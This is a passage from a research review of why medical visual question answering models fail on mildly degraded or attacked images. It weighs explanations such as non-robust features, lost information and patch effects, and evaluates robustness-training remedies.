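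Loughzali and colleagues nevertheless warn that the same perturbations may arise from ordinary acquisition, compression and transmission, so these failures could occur without an attacker. Pramana and colleagues suggest something similar about variations in image acquisition. Random noise is very unlikely to cause such failures. In the linear example, the effect of noise would have to be 224 standard deviations from its average to match that of an attack of the same size, and in the LLaVA-Med test random changes did no harm. It is less clear whether compression could cause them, because its errors depend on the image's content. Only a test with compressed images could show whether it does.

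In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of corruptions, including blur, noise, compression and changes in contrast, but tested image classifiers. Their attack, also limited to 4 grey levels, reduced the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks to practically zero. On average, the corruptions reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 24.9% on tissue images and from 82.9% to 27.7% on OCT scans. These losses of 64 and 55 points are about ten times those in MedQ-Deg.

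The networks were small, were not pretrained and used images of 32 by 32 pixels. At that size, the ratio between worst-case and random effects in the linear example is only 32 for a greyscale image, so noise cancels out less than it would in a larger one. Mouton and colleagues did not check whether a specialist could still read the corrupted images. Their results show that ordinary corruptions can harm some medical networks nearly as much as an attack, but they are weak evidence of how much performance a large vision-language model loses on a mildly degraded scan.

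## Do these failures show that models rely on non-robust features?

Medical VQA models lose accuracy on mildly degraded images, which is consistent with their relying on non-robust features but doesn't prove that they do. Small medical image classifiers do learn such features, and networks trained to avoid them usually handle corrupted images better. But that evidence comes from classifiers, and several other explanations also fit the losses in medical VQA.

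The argument starts from the fact that an image can contain patterns that predict the correct answer but people can't see. Training adjusts a model to give more correct answers, so the model will pick up any pattern that helps, visible or not. If a slight blur disturbs an invisible pattern, the model can answer wrongly even though a doctor can still read the anatomy.

There is good evidence that non-robust features exist and that networks learn them. It is less certain that mild shifts disturb them, because researchers define these features by what an adversarial attack can do to them, and blur or rotation alters an image in other ways.

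### What makes a feature non-robust

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. Suppose the label y is +1 for a diseased patient and −1 for a healthy one, and f averages zero over all images. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

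Here E is the average over all images. The feature is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the most harmful change δ from a permitted set of small changes Δ:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0, with the minimum taken over δ in Δ

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. An attacker can make it point to the wrong label.

Suppose every X-ray of a diseased patient carries a faint chessboard pattern that makes alternate pixels one grey level brighter and the rest one grey level darker. X-rays of healthy patients carry the reverse pattern. On a 224 by 224 image, a feature that adds the pixel values on the white squares and subtracts those on the black squares would be +50,176 for a diseased patient and −50,176 for a healthy one, ignoring everything else in the picture. This feature predicts the label perfectly and nobody can see the pattern, but an attacker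 can reverse the pattern by changing each pixel by two grey levels. The same attack would hardly affect a feature that measures whether a large area of the lung is 50 grey levels brighter than normal.

Ilyas and colleagues point out that the loss minimized in ordinary training depends only on how well a feature predicts the label, so training does not favor the lung feature over an equally predictive one.

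The chessboard also shows that a non-robust feature can survive some mild shifts. Brightening the whole image doesn't change the feature's value, because the changes to the added and subtracted pixels cancel. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels typically changes it by 10 × √50,176 = 2,240, or about 4%. But averaging each pixel with its right-hand neighbour, a very slight blur, erases the pattern, and moving the image one pixel sideways reverses it.

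Real features are more complicated, but this resembles what Saxena and colleagues found on general images. Changes that moved or resampled pixels did the most damage there, and darkening did little. The resemblance is only suggestive, because other explanations predict the same pattern.

### The relabelling experiment

To find out whether networks learn from such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then altered each training image slightly so that the network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and changed its label to match. A photograph of a dog might now be labeled "cat", although it still looked like a dog to a person. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

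The new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the original network, the new one should have learned nothing useful. On a simplified version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, accuracy was 87.9% after relabelling and 96.6% after normal training.

One objection is that the alterations may also have slightly strengthened visible features of the new class, and that the network learned a little from those. Ilyas and colleagues therefore ran a version in which each class was always given its own wrong label, so that all dogs might be labeled as cats, for example. A network that learned the visible features of these images would call a real dog a cat and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the simplified ImageNet,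 so it must have learned mostly from patterns that people don't notice.

They also made filtered training images that kept only the features used by an attack-resistant network. Ordinary training on those images produced a network with some resistance to attack. This finding has held up less well than the relabelling result. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the relabelling result, but their network trained on the filtered images kept only 2.0% accuracy under an attack of up to 8 grey levels, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly to resist attacks. They conclude that the filtered images still contain non-robust features.

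### The same experiment on medical images

Mouton and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images from the MedMNIST collection, with changes of up to 4 grey levels per pixel. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight. Networks trained only on relabelled images reached 59.24% on PathMNIST (tissue images), where guessing would score 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), where guessing would score 50%.

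The X-ray result is especially striking because PneumoniaMNIST has only two classes. If the new label always differed from the true one, every visible sign of pneumonia was paired with the wrong label during training. For the datasets with more classes, Mouton and colleagues chose the new labels at random and did not run the version with fixed wrong labels, so visible features may have contributed a little to those results.

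They then trained networks to rely mainly on robust features by penalizing a network whenever a small adversarial change altered its output. The table compares these networks with ordinary ones.

| Dataset | Training | Clean images | Corrupted images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue) | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% | 63.7 |
| PathMNIST (tissue) | Robust | 76.08% | 45.78% | 30.3 |
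| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% | 55.2 |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | Robust | 72.60% | 60.90% | 11.7 |

Robust training lowered clean accuracy by 10 to 12 points but raised accuracy on corrupted images by 21 points for tissue and 33 for retinal scans. If its only effect was to remove non-robust features, these features would account for about half of the accuracy the ordinary network lost on tissue images and about four fifths on retinal scans. Even then, the tissue network would have lost 30 points for some other reason. But robust training also shows the network many altered images, which could help by making such images more familiar. A comparison with networks trained on randomly altered images would have helped to separate the two effects.

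PneumoniaMNIST was an exception. The robust network was not the best on its corrupted images, and the network trained only on non-robust features still did well on them. Patterns that an attack could reverse with a change of 4 grey levels therefore remained useful after blur, noise and compression, so a model can rely on non-robust features without being fragile under mild shift.

Applying these results to medical VQA requires further assumptions. The results come from small convolutional networks and 32 by 32 images. A medical VQA model usually has a large pretrained encoder of a different design and takes larger images, and its answer also depends on the question. Mouton and colleagues expect similar trends with newer architectures and higher resolutions but did not test this.

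### Whether pretrained encoders learn the same features

How an encoder was trained may determine which brittle patterns it picks up. Many vision-language models take their encoder from CLIP or a similar system, which was trained to match pictures with captions rather than sort them into classes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the non-robust features of ordinary classifiers are useful to networks that learn without labels, including networks trained by contrastive learning, which learn to give two altered copies of the same picture similar features.

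On CIFAR-10, an encoder trained this way on images containing only robust features kept 79% of the accuracy it reached with the original images, compared with 43% for images containing only non-robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method and not generally useful information about the image.

This weakens the case that the patterns Mouton and colleagues found also cause the failures of medical VQA models. Pretrained encoders may still have brittle features, though, because each training method may produce its own. When Loughzali and colleagues attacked the encoder of one version of LLaVA-Med, only 1% of the model's answers were correct, which shows that at least one such encoder is easy to disturb.

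A successful attack doesn't prove that a model relies on non-robust features either. Crawford and colleagues separate attacks that manipulate predictive patterns from what they call adversarial bugs, which exploit a blind spot in one network. To tell them apart, they trained four more copies of the same network from different random starting points. The copies should learn the same predictive patterns but have different blind spots, so an attack that also changes the copies' outputs has probably manipulated a predictive pattern.

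Ordinary attacks of up to 16 grey levels were mostly of that kind. After small random crops, rotations or colour changes, 95.1% of the attacked images still received the wrong label the attacker wanted. The researchers also built attacks designed not to affect the other copies. Of the images attacked this way, only 3.9% still received the attacker's label after the same random changes, and 85.7% returned to the correct one. With weak attacks, a sizable share of the successes were bugs. We therefore can't tell how much a medical VQA model depends on non-robust features from the large accuracy drops that Pramana and colleagues measured under attack alone.

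Non-robust features may also be less alien than the chessboard example suggests. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small but highly predictive parts of things people recognize, such as a cat's whiskers. In a chest X-ray, the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung might be such a feature. It is faint and easy to erase, but radiologists look for it. A model that relied on this line would be using a medically valid sign, yet it might still fail if a blur erased the line and left other signs of the collapse readable.

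### Fine detail and coarse structure

Corruptions can show which parts of an image a network uses. An image can be split into components of different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness, such as the broad shape of a lung, while high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs that kept only the highest frequencies. The networks reached 50% accuracy using detail that people could barely see. This shows that the detail is predictive, but it doesn't show how much a network relies on it when given the whole image.

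Yin and colleagues then compared ordinary networks with networks trained on noisy images. The table gives accuracy averaged over five severity levels.

| Test images | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, noise-trained | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 76.2% | 74.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 42.9% | 68.2% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 41.9% | 52.2% |
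| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 57.2% | 47.4% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 44.5% | 35.8% |

Training on noise greatly improved accuracy under noise and glass blur, which mainly affect high frequencies, but lowered it under fog and reduced contrast, which mainly affect low ones. This is probably because the networks learned to ignore fine detail and depend more on coarse structure. The noise-trained network did far better than the ordinary one when the researchers added only high-frequency noise, but it made more than twice as many errors when they confined the noise to the lowest frequencies.

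Frequency doesn't explain everything, however. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. Its accuracy on the heaviest fog should have improved but fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

In vision-language models, fine detail does not seem to be more fragile than coarse shape. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, added noise in different frequency bands to general images and found that high-frequency noise changed answers about as often as low-frequency noise. They suggest that these models depend on how coarse and fine information line up. If so, a small rotation could cause an error without removing anything from the image, because it moves edges away from their usual positions in the encoder's input.

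### Lost information and unfamiliar images

The simplest alternative explanation is that degradation removes the information needed to answer. This can't fully explain failures under a mild shift, since a specialist can still answer the question. But it could account for an unknown part of the 5.8-point loss at the heavier level of MedQ-Deg, where doctors might make more mistakes too.

In Yin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, shot noise lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 28.5 points, from 96.3% to 67.7%. A network trained on noise classified 92.3% of the same noisy images correctly, so at least that share must still have contained enough information to classify them. Missing information can therefore explain at most about 4 of the 28.5 points.

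A model can also lose information that a doctor still has. Many models shrink an image before analyzing it, and a fine fracture line might remain visible after either a slight blur or the shrinking, but not after both. A doctor viewing the blurred image at full size would still see the fracture.

Another possibility is that degraded images are unlike anything in the training data. Liu and colleagues give this as the reason models do so badly on sparse-view CT. This explanation overlaps with non-robust features, because any image without a texture the model relies on will be unfamiliar to it. But unfamiliarity alone should lower accuracy on any sufficiently unusual image, even if it keeps the patterns the model relies on.

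The contrast results suggest that unfamiliarity is not the full explanation. Low-contrast images were equally new to both CIFAR-10 networks, yet the network trained on noise was 25 points less accurate on them. Training on noise must have changed which features the network used.

Yin and colleagues also trained networks on every corruption except the one used for testing. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 90.2% under reduced contrast and from 54.3% to 90.2% under impulse noise. A corruption that a network never saw in training therefore need not reduce its accuracy much. The impulse-noise result is weaker evidence for this than the size of the gain suggests, because the training images included other kinds of noise.

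### Resizing and patches

Some failures may come from how the encoder divides up the image. A common encoder design cuts an image of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. If the image shifts sideways by 7 pixels, every edge in it moves within its patch or into the next one, so the encoder receives a different set of patches. Shrinking an image can have a similar effect. When a CT slice goes from 512 to 336 pixels across, a thin bright line may fall within one new pixel or be split between two fainter ones, depending on its exact position.

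Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) found in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often failed after an image moved by only a few pixels. Such a shift removes almost no information and doesn't make the image look unusual.

Wani and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen3-VL-2B with general images, shifting each image so that pixels leaving one side reappeared on the other. The shifts changed 6.2% of answers, and rotation changed 12.2%. They report that 37.6% of images had at least one changed answer, but that figure combines about 24 altered copies of each image, some with a suggested answer written across the picture.

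Among 27,944 shifted images, 694 correct answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became correct, so accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. Sensitivity to patch boundaries can therefore explain why individual answers are unstable, but it may contribute little to an average loss of several points. The small loss is also evidence against heavy reliance on anything as position-dependent as the chessboard pattern, because shifting the images would have damaged such a feature and lowered accuracy much more. Rotation lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, with 390 correct answers lost and 262 gained among 6,986 images.

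Many of these answers may have scored only slightly higher than the alternatives. Rotation moved the model's internal representation of its answer by only 8.8% of the typical distance between unrelated images, and Rosenfeld and colleagues found that when an answer stayed the same under small changes, it was more likely to have been correct originally. Narrow margins can't explain every failure in medical VQA, though, because in Hao and Floresca's tests noise also changed many answers that MedGemma had given confidently.

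### Weak links between image and language

A medical VQA model could also receive good image features and fail to use them. *Beyond Accuracy*, an ICML 2026 study of encoders and fusion in medical VQA, tries to separate three possible sources of failure on SLAKE, PathVQA and VQA-RAD: unstable encoder features, errors that spread between the image and the text, and a fusion step that amplifies them.

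Changing only the encoder altered the robustness drop by up to 25% and calibration by up to 12%. Perturbations that affected the connection between image and text reduced accuracy more than purely visual or purely textual perturbations did. The study takes this as a sign that misalignment between image and text is a major cause of failure. However, if those perturbations altered both inputs, they may have done more damage simply because they changed more.

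The study also measured drift, meaning how far a perturbation moved the fused representation of image and question. Drift correlated with the loss of accuracy, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.79, where 1 would mean that more drift always went with a larger loss. The fused representation is therefore a useful place to look for problems, but the correlation doesn't show that fusion causes them. Fusion comes after the encoder, so unstable encoder features would also make the fused representation drift. Reliance on non-robust features, unfamiliar images and poor handling of patches would all produce the same correlation.

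Adding noise to the encoder's output can hurt performance even when the image is unchanged. *Noise-Aware Visual Representation Learning for Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) describes tests on SLAKE and PathVQA with noise added directly to the image features. On PathVQA, a model trained to remove noise from the features before using them was much more robust to this noise than a similar model without that training, but less accurate on clean features. Random noise may not change the features in the same way that blur or motion does.

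Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Hype*, used clean images to find which stage limits the performance of 14 open medical models. At each layer from the encoder to the end of the language model, they trained probes, small classifiers that try to read the correct diagnosis from a model's internal features. If a probe succeeds at one layer and fails at a later one, the information became harder to read between them.

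The connector, which passes image features to the language model, made little difference, while results from the encoder and the language model varied widely. The encoder clearly limited accuracy on chest X-rays. A probe on MedGemma 1.5's encoder detected pneumonia with 69.9% accuracy, and fine-tuning the whole model to answer in words gave 70.0%. Training the encoder directly to classify the X-rays gave 85.2%, so the X-rays contained the necessary information, but the original encoder had not made it easy to read. Some failures on degraded images may therefore start with features that were poor even on clean images. The final answer often differed in accuracy from a probe on the language model's last layer, so a model can hold useful information and still answer wrongly.

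### An experiment to separate the explanations

A useful experiment would test one open medical VQA model on yes/no questions about visible findings, using clean images and altered versions that radiologists had confirmed were still readable. It would focus on questions the model answered correctly for the clean image but incorrectly for the altered one.

Probes could help locate these failures within the model. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses them on charts to distinguish cases where the encoder never represented the relevant information from cases where the language model failed to extract it. For medical VQA, researchers could train one probe on the encoder's features for clean images and another on its features for altered images, then test both on held-out altered images. If the clean-image probe detects the lesion, the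 failure lies after the encoder. If only the altered-image probe detects it, the information is present but in a form the rest of the model has not learned to use.

If both probes fail, the encoder may have lost the information, or the probes may be too simple. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) checks whether its probes are too simple by testing them on a matched set of images that the models respond to, where the probes reach 86% to 91% accuracy. It also tries a more flexible probe, which adds at most 2 points. A separate network trained directly on the altered pixels would show whether the information was still in the image.

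Probes can't show whether the features that failed were non-robust ones. To test this, researchers could repeat the relabelling experiment on the VQA model. They would alter each training image slightly so that a fine-tuned model gave the opposite answer, swap "yes" and "no" to match, and fine-tune a fresh copy on the result. Each question wording would need as many "yes" answers as "no" answers, because otherwise swapping them would also reverse what the model could guess from the text. A control copy would train on the same swapped answers with random changes to the images. It should learn the visible findings backwards and score below 50% on clean images, so a score above 50% for the first copy would reveal useful non-robust features.

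The table lists the result that would support each explanation.

| Explanation | Supporting result |
|---|---|
| Lost information | Both probes fail, and so does a network trained on the altered pixels |
| Unfamiliar images | Accuracy falls about equally for all changes that move the encoder's features equally far from those of the training images |
| Resizing and patches | Moving the image by half a patch changes many more answers than moving it by a whole patch |
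| Weak link between image and language | The probe trained on clean features still succeeds, but the model answers wrongly |
| Non-robust features | The copy trained on relabelled images scores above 50% on clean images, and the mild shifts that erase this lead are the ones that harm the ordinary model most |

Several of these explanations could be true of the same model, so the experiment should measure how many failures fit each one. Suppose mild blur causes a model to miss 100 questions it had answered correctly. If the clean-image probe gets 40 of them right and the probe trained on altered images gets another 35, then 40 failures arose after the encoder, 35 came from features that had changed form, and the other 25 involved information that the encoder had lost or never received.

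## Does training for robustness remove the weakness?

Training can remove much of a particular weakness, but none of the main remedies has yet protected a medical VQA model in a test on image corruptions absent from its training data. Still, if one specific change to a model's training stops it from failing, that change is a clue to why it failed before.

### Training on attacked images

Pramana and colleagues' training method, SafeMed-R1, produced the largest improvement. Their model first learns to reproduce correct answers in a fixed format. The version that writes out its reasoning then goes through reinforcement learning. It writes several responses to each question, a separate model scores the reasoning in each, and training makes the responses that score above the average for that question more likely.

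Throughout, an attack alters the input before the model trains on it. The attack takes five small steps, each in a direction that makes the model do worse, and trims the total change to a fixed maximum size. Training therefore looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ) ]

where x is the input, δ is a change from the permitted set Δ, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model does.

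Adversarial training raised the reasoning version's accuracy under attack from 25.14% to 84.45% but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 94.25% to 91.47%. The version that answers directly rose from 26.07% to 82.27% under attack and fell from 95.43% to 92.77% on clean images. Adversarial training took a third longer than standard training, 192 hours instead of 144 for each type of imaging.

A loss of less than three points suggests that the model hardly needed the patterns the attack exploits, which fits the idea that it had learned non-robust features during ordinary fine-tuning. But Pramana and colleagues used the same kind of attack for training and testing, and they acknowledge that they did not try other kinds, so the model may have learned to resist only this one.

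They did not test ordinary corruptions. They also describe randomized smoothing, a defence in which the model answers the question for many noisy copies of an image and the most common answer is chosen. Testing this would at least have shown how the model handles random noise, but they report no results, citing the computing cost. The outcome for blur or poor exposure is hard to predict. The attack-resistant classifiers that Mouton and colleagues trained usually did better on corrupted images, but training on noise made the photograph classifiers of Yin and colleagues worse on fog and low contrast.

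### Training on noisy and incomplete inputs

Robustness training can also start before a model sees any questions. In *Robust Pre-Training of Medical Vision-and-Language Models*, Filvantorkaman and Piri (2026) used almost 300,000 captioned medical images. Their method, Robust-MMR, hides parts of each image and caption and trains the model to reconstruct them. It also adds noise, changes the contrast, removes image regions and cuts the text short.

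Two penalties shape the features the model learns. Domain consistency applies to pairs of cases that mean much the same but come from different sources. If Zᵢ and Zⱼ are the features of two such cases, the penalty is

‖Zᵢ − Zⱼ‖²

so the model does better when it ignores differences between the sources. A similar penalty, for modality resilience, keeps the features of the image alone and the text alone close to those of the two combined, which should help when either is damaged.

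Filvantorkaman and Piri fine-tuned the model on questions, then tested it on standard data and on data with noisy images and shortened text. The other models in the table are earlier medical VQA systems. VQA-2019 is another medical question set.

| Model | VQA-RAD, standard | VQA-RAD, perturbed | Drop in points | SLAKE, perturbed | VQA-2019, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAN | 76.0% | 68.2% | 7.8 | 65.1% | 66.3% |
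| MEVF | 77.0% | 69.4% | 7.6 | 66.8% | 68.1% |
| CPRD | 78.2% | 71.0% | 7.2 | 68.5% | 69.6% |
| Robust-MMR | 80.4% | 75.6% | 4.8 | 73.9% | 76.8% |

Robust-MMR lost less accuracy than the others and had the highest standard accuracy, so there is no sign that robustness training reduced accuracy on clean images. But the noise and shortened text in the test were also part of its pre-training, so the result shows robustness to the kinds of damage it was trained on.

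The older systems differ from Robust-MMR in many ways, so a fairer comparison is with the same model without its robustness components. That model scored 69.1% on perturbed VQA-RAD. Adding the altered inputs raised this to 71.8%, domain consistency to 73.9% and modality resilience to 75.6%. The paper doesn't report clean scores for these partial versions. If the plain model scored 73.9% on clean data, its drop would also be 4.8 points, and the additions would have raised accuracy overall without making the model less fragile.

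The baseline figures are also inconsistent. Another table in the paper gives VQA-RAD accuracy as 83.2% for CPRD, compared with 78.2% here, and 83.3% for Robust-MMR, compared with 80.4% here. The paper does not explain the difference, which for CPRD is larger than the 2.4 points by which Robust-MMR reduced the drop.

### Fine-tuning on a few clean images

In *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025) tested on unseen corruptions, but for image classification rather than visual question answering. They built RobustMedCLIP by using LoRA to fine-tune BioMedCLIP's image encoder on at most 10% of the training images, all of them clean. They tested seven corruptions at five severity levels across ten medical image datasets.

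The main measure, mean corruption error, is a model's error rate on corrupted images divided by that of CLIP, a general model. On blood-cell images, it fell from 112.4% for BioMedCLIP to 70.1% for RobustMedCLIP. The accuracies don't support the large gain in robustness that this drop suggests.

| Share of training images used | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
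| None (BioMedCLIP) | 8.6% | 8.3% | 0.3 |
| 1% | 46.4% | 31.2% | 15.1 |
| 3% | 66.5% | 32.2% | 34.2 |
| 7% | 73.3% | 44.8% | 28.5 |
| 10% | 80.1% | 42.7% | 37.3 |

Before fine-tuning, BioMedCLIP could not do this eight-class task, so it had no accuracy for corruption to reduce. Fine-tuning taught it the task, and about half of the gain in accuracy remained on corrupted images. Fine-tuning on 10% of the images instead of 7% raised accuracy on clean images by almost seven points but lowered it on corrupted images by two.

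The other image sets show a similar pattern. RobustMedCLIP was more accurate than BioMedCLIP on corrupted images in eight of the ten sets, but its gap between clean and corrupted accuracy was larger in nine. On both sets of retinal photographs, it was less accurate on corrupted images than CLIP, which had no medical fine-tuning.

Whether this counts as a remedy depends on the purpose. A laboratory that has to classify blurred cells would much rather have 43% accuracy than 8%. But the result also suggests that models learning a task from clean images pick up brittle features along with useful ones, which may explain their brittleness.

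### Correcting the features without training

In *Perceive and Calibrate*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) adjust the output of the model's image encoder without changing the model's weights. They first collect 100 pairs of clean and damaged images and record the encoder's features for each. At every layer, they group these features into eight clusters per condition, such as "CT, low dose" or "MRI, normal".

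A new image goes to the condition whose clusters its features most resemble, by majority vote across the layers. If that condition is normal, nothing changes. Otherwise the method adds a small correction at each layer,

f′ = f + 0.05p

where f is the image's feature vector and p is the main direction that leads from damaged to clean features in the matching cluster.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on closed SLAKE questions. Aliasing folds anatomy from outside the field of view back into the image, and banding covers the image with stripes.

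| Artefact | Clean | Damaged | Corrected | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, patient motion | 77.1% | 70.5% | 75.4% | 75% |
| MRI, aliasing | 77.1% | 54.1% | 60.3% | 27% |
| MRI, banding | 77.1% | 75.4% | 77.0% | 97% |
| CT, sparse-view | 73.5% | 59.9% | 63.1% | 24% |
| CT, low dose | 73.5% | 65.9% | 67.9% | 27% |
| X-ray, patient motion | 88.9% | 80.6% | 87.5% | 83% |

These percentages are based on few questions. The scores without correction are consistent with test sets of 61 MRI and 72 X-ray questions, so the gains under patient motion amount to three more correct answers for MRI and five for X-rays. On a larger set of multiple-choice questions from OmniMedVQA, the gains were between 1.0 and 4.3 points.

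Even so, this method tests the cause more directly than the other remedies do. The language model stays the same and receives no new information about the image, yet some answers become correct again. In those cases, the damaged features must still have contained what the model needed, in a form it could not use. The correction recovered only about a quarter of the loss from sparse-view CT. The remaining loss may be due to information the encoder had lost, or to damage too varied for one correction per cluster. Aliasing is also a poor guide to mild shift, because Xu and colleagues describe it as destroying the overall structure of the image.

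The correction has to match the type of damage. When Xu and colleagues used a single cluster for low-dose CT instead of eight, accuracy fell to 61.4%, below the 65.9% without any correction. The method had example pairs for all six artefacts in the test. An unfamiliar artefact would get a correction meant for something else, or none. The main results give accuracy on clean images only for the unmodified model, so they do not show how often the method mistakes a clean image for a damaged one and makes the answer worse.

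On RobustMed-Bench, training on SLAKE's questions did not make the medical model Lingshu robust to damage in the dataset's images. Lingshu lost only 1.4 points on closed questions about sparse-view CT slices, but its word-overlap score on open questions fell from 75.1 to 59.8, the largest loss of the five models tested. With MRI aliasing, its score on closed questions fell by 35.2 points.

### Training on rephrased questions

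The evidence that training helps is stronger for changes in wording. Jiang and colleagues, who built the RoMed dataset of rephrased questions, combine two training objectives. Consistency learning trains the model to answer the original question and three rephrased versions correctly. Contrastive learning makes the model's internal representations of these four versions more similar to each other and less similar to those of unrelated questions.

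The results below are for the closed questions and a version of LLaVA-Med built on the Phi-2 language model.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, original to rephrased | Drop in points | Combined training, original to rephrased | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 79.8% to 63.9% | 15.9 | 88.2% to 81.4% | 6.8 |
| SLAKE | 86.5% to 71.9% | 14.6 | 88.5% to 82.7% | 5.8 |
| PathVQA | 90.4% to 64.1% | 26.3 | 90.7% to 82.8% | 7.9 |

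Accuracy also rose on the original questions, so the training had no visible downside. Consistency improved by less than the 50% that the abstract reports. The mean absolute deviation, one of the paper's measures of how much answers vary within a group of rephrased questions, fell by 18–28%.

Most of the accuracy gain came from the contrastive objective. On rephrased VQA-RAD questions, consistency learning alone raised accuracy from 63.9% to 65.0%, contrastive learning alone to 74.6%, and the two together to 81.4%. The weak effect of consistency learning is not surprising, because its loss is the ordinary training loss summed over the four versions. The model evidently had to learn that the different wordings belong together, in addition to seeing more varied examples. This supports the view that it had been tying answers to particular phrases.

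As with the image remedies, the training and test questions came from the same procedure, with the same three levels of rephrasing, so the results don't show whether the model could handle a hurried clinician's abbreviations. The same objective could treat a clean scan and a blurred copy as two versions of one case, but Jiang and colleagues did not corrupt any images, so their results don't show how well that would work.

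### Whether LoRA makes models more fragile

Several of these methods use LoRA, which Cui and colleagues conclude is itself a source of fragility. They compared ways of fine-tuning two segmentation models, which outline structures such as tumours instead of answering questions. They measured intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines divided by the total area the two cover. Corruption lowered IoU by an average of 0.048 after LoRA and 0.025 after full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights.

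Most of that gap comes from SAM-Med2D, which lost 0.051 with LoRA and 0.019 with full fine-tuning under general corruptions such as blur and noise. MedSAM lost 0.025 with LoRA and 0.021 with full fine-tuning, and it was more robust with LoRA on three of the five datasets. The LoRA versions were also worse on clean images. On brain tumours, for example, MedSAM scored 0.762 with LoRA and 0.878 with full fine-tuning. Cui and colleagues describe one learning rate and one training length for all the methods, so LoRA may have been poorly tuned.

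Kahl and colleagues compared four methods on medical VQA and found that none was consistently best. Besides full fine-tuning and LoRA, they tested prompt tuning, which learns a few extra input vectors, and (IA)³, which learns to scale some of the model's internal signals up or down. On closed SLAKE questions, LoRA had a relative robustness of 48%, compared with 65% for prompt tuning and 68% for (IA)³, but it was the most accurate method on data like the training data. Full fine-tuning was no more robust than the other three. The type of shift generally affected robustness more than the choice of method did.

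These findings are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Cui and colleagues measured how precisely a model draws boundaries on corrupted images. Kahl and colleagues measured whether answers were correct when the kind of case changed, for example when a model trained on CT and MRI was tested on X-rays. A method can fail to keep boundaries stable under noise and still transfer well to new questions. The one corruption test by Kahl and colleagues used only (IA)³, so neither study compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on corrupted images in medical VQA.

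SafeMed-R1 is evidence against LoRA itself being the cause of the weakness. Pramana and colleagues used LoRA to train both the ordinary and the adversarial versions of their model. When answering directly under attack, the ordinary version scored about 26% and the adversarial version about 82%. Since both versions used LoRA, the difference came from the examples they were trained on.

### Fine-tuned grounding and untrained question answering

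Cui and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning in general makes vision-language models less robust. They used LoRA to train MedGemma for visual grounding, in which the model draws a box around a named structure. Corruption reduced its accuracy on this task from 65.4% to 22.3%, but by only 3.1 points on VQA, for which it had no further training.

This comparison changes the task as well as the training, and grounding may be fragile for reasons unrelated to the training. A box counts as correct if its IoU with the reference box is at least 0.5. If the model draws a box of the right size, 100 pixels wide, but places it 33 pixels too far to the left, the IoU is 67/133 = 0.504 and the box is correct. Shifting it one more pixel lowers the IoU to 66/134 = 0.493, which is below the threshold. A shift that small would rarely change the answer to a question about which organ is visible.

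Some of the perturbations also rotate, scale or move the image, and Cui and colleagues do not say whether they moved the reference boxes to match. Mismatched boxes cannot explain the whole loss, because compression and noise, which leave everything in place, caused the largest losses.

Testing grounding without fine-tuning would not show how fine-tuning affects robustness either. The general models that attempted grounding scored between 0% and 10% on clean images, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A useful comparison would use only VQA and start with three copies of one model. One copy would get no further training, and the other two would be trained on the same questions, one with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning, until they reached equal accuracy on clean images. All three would then be tested on the same mildly corrupted images. Training additional copies on some corruptions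 and testing them on others would show whether robustness training also helps with corruptions that were not in the training data.

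## Do results on artificial corruptions carry over to real clinical shifts?

Results on artificial corruptions carry over only partly to real clinical shifts. The models that do best on artificially degraded medical images also tend to do best on images with real degradation, but no study has shown that both kinds of degradation reduce a model's accuracy by the same amount. Corruption tests are a poorer guide to how models handle other changes found in clinics, such as unusual anatomy.

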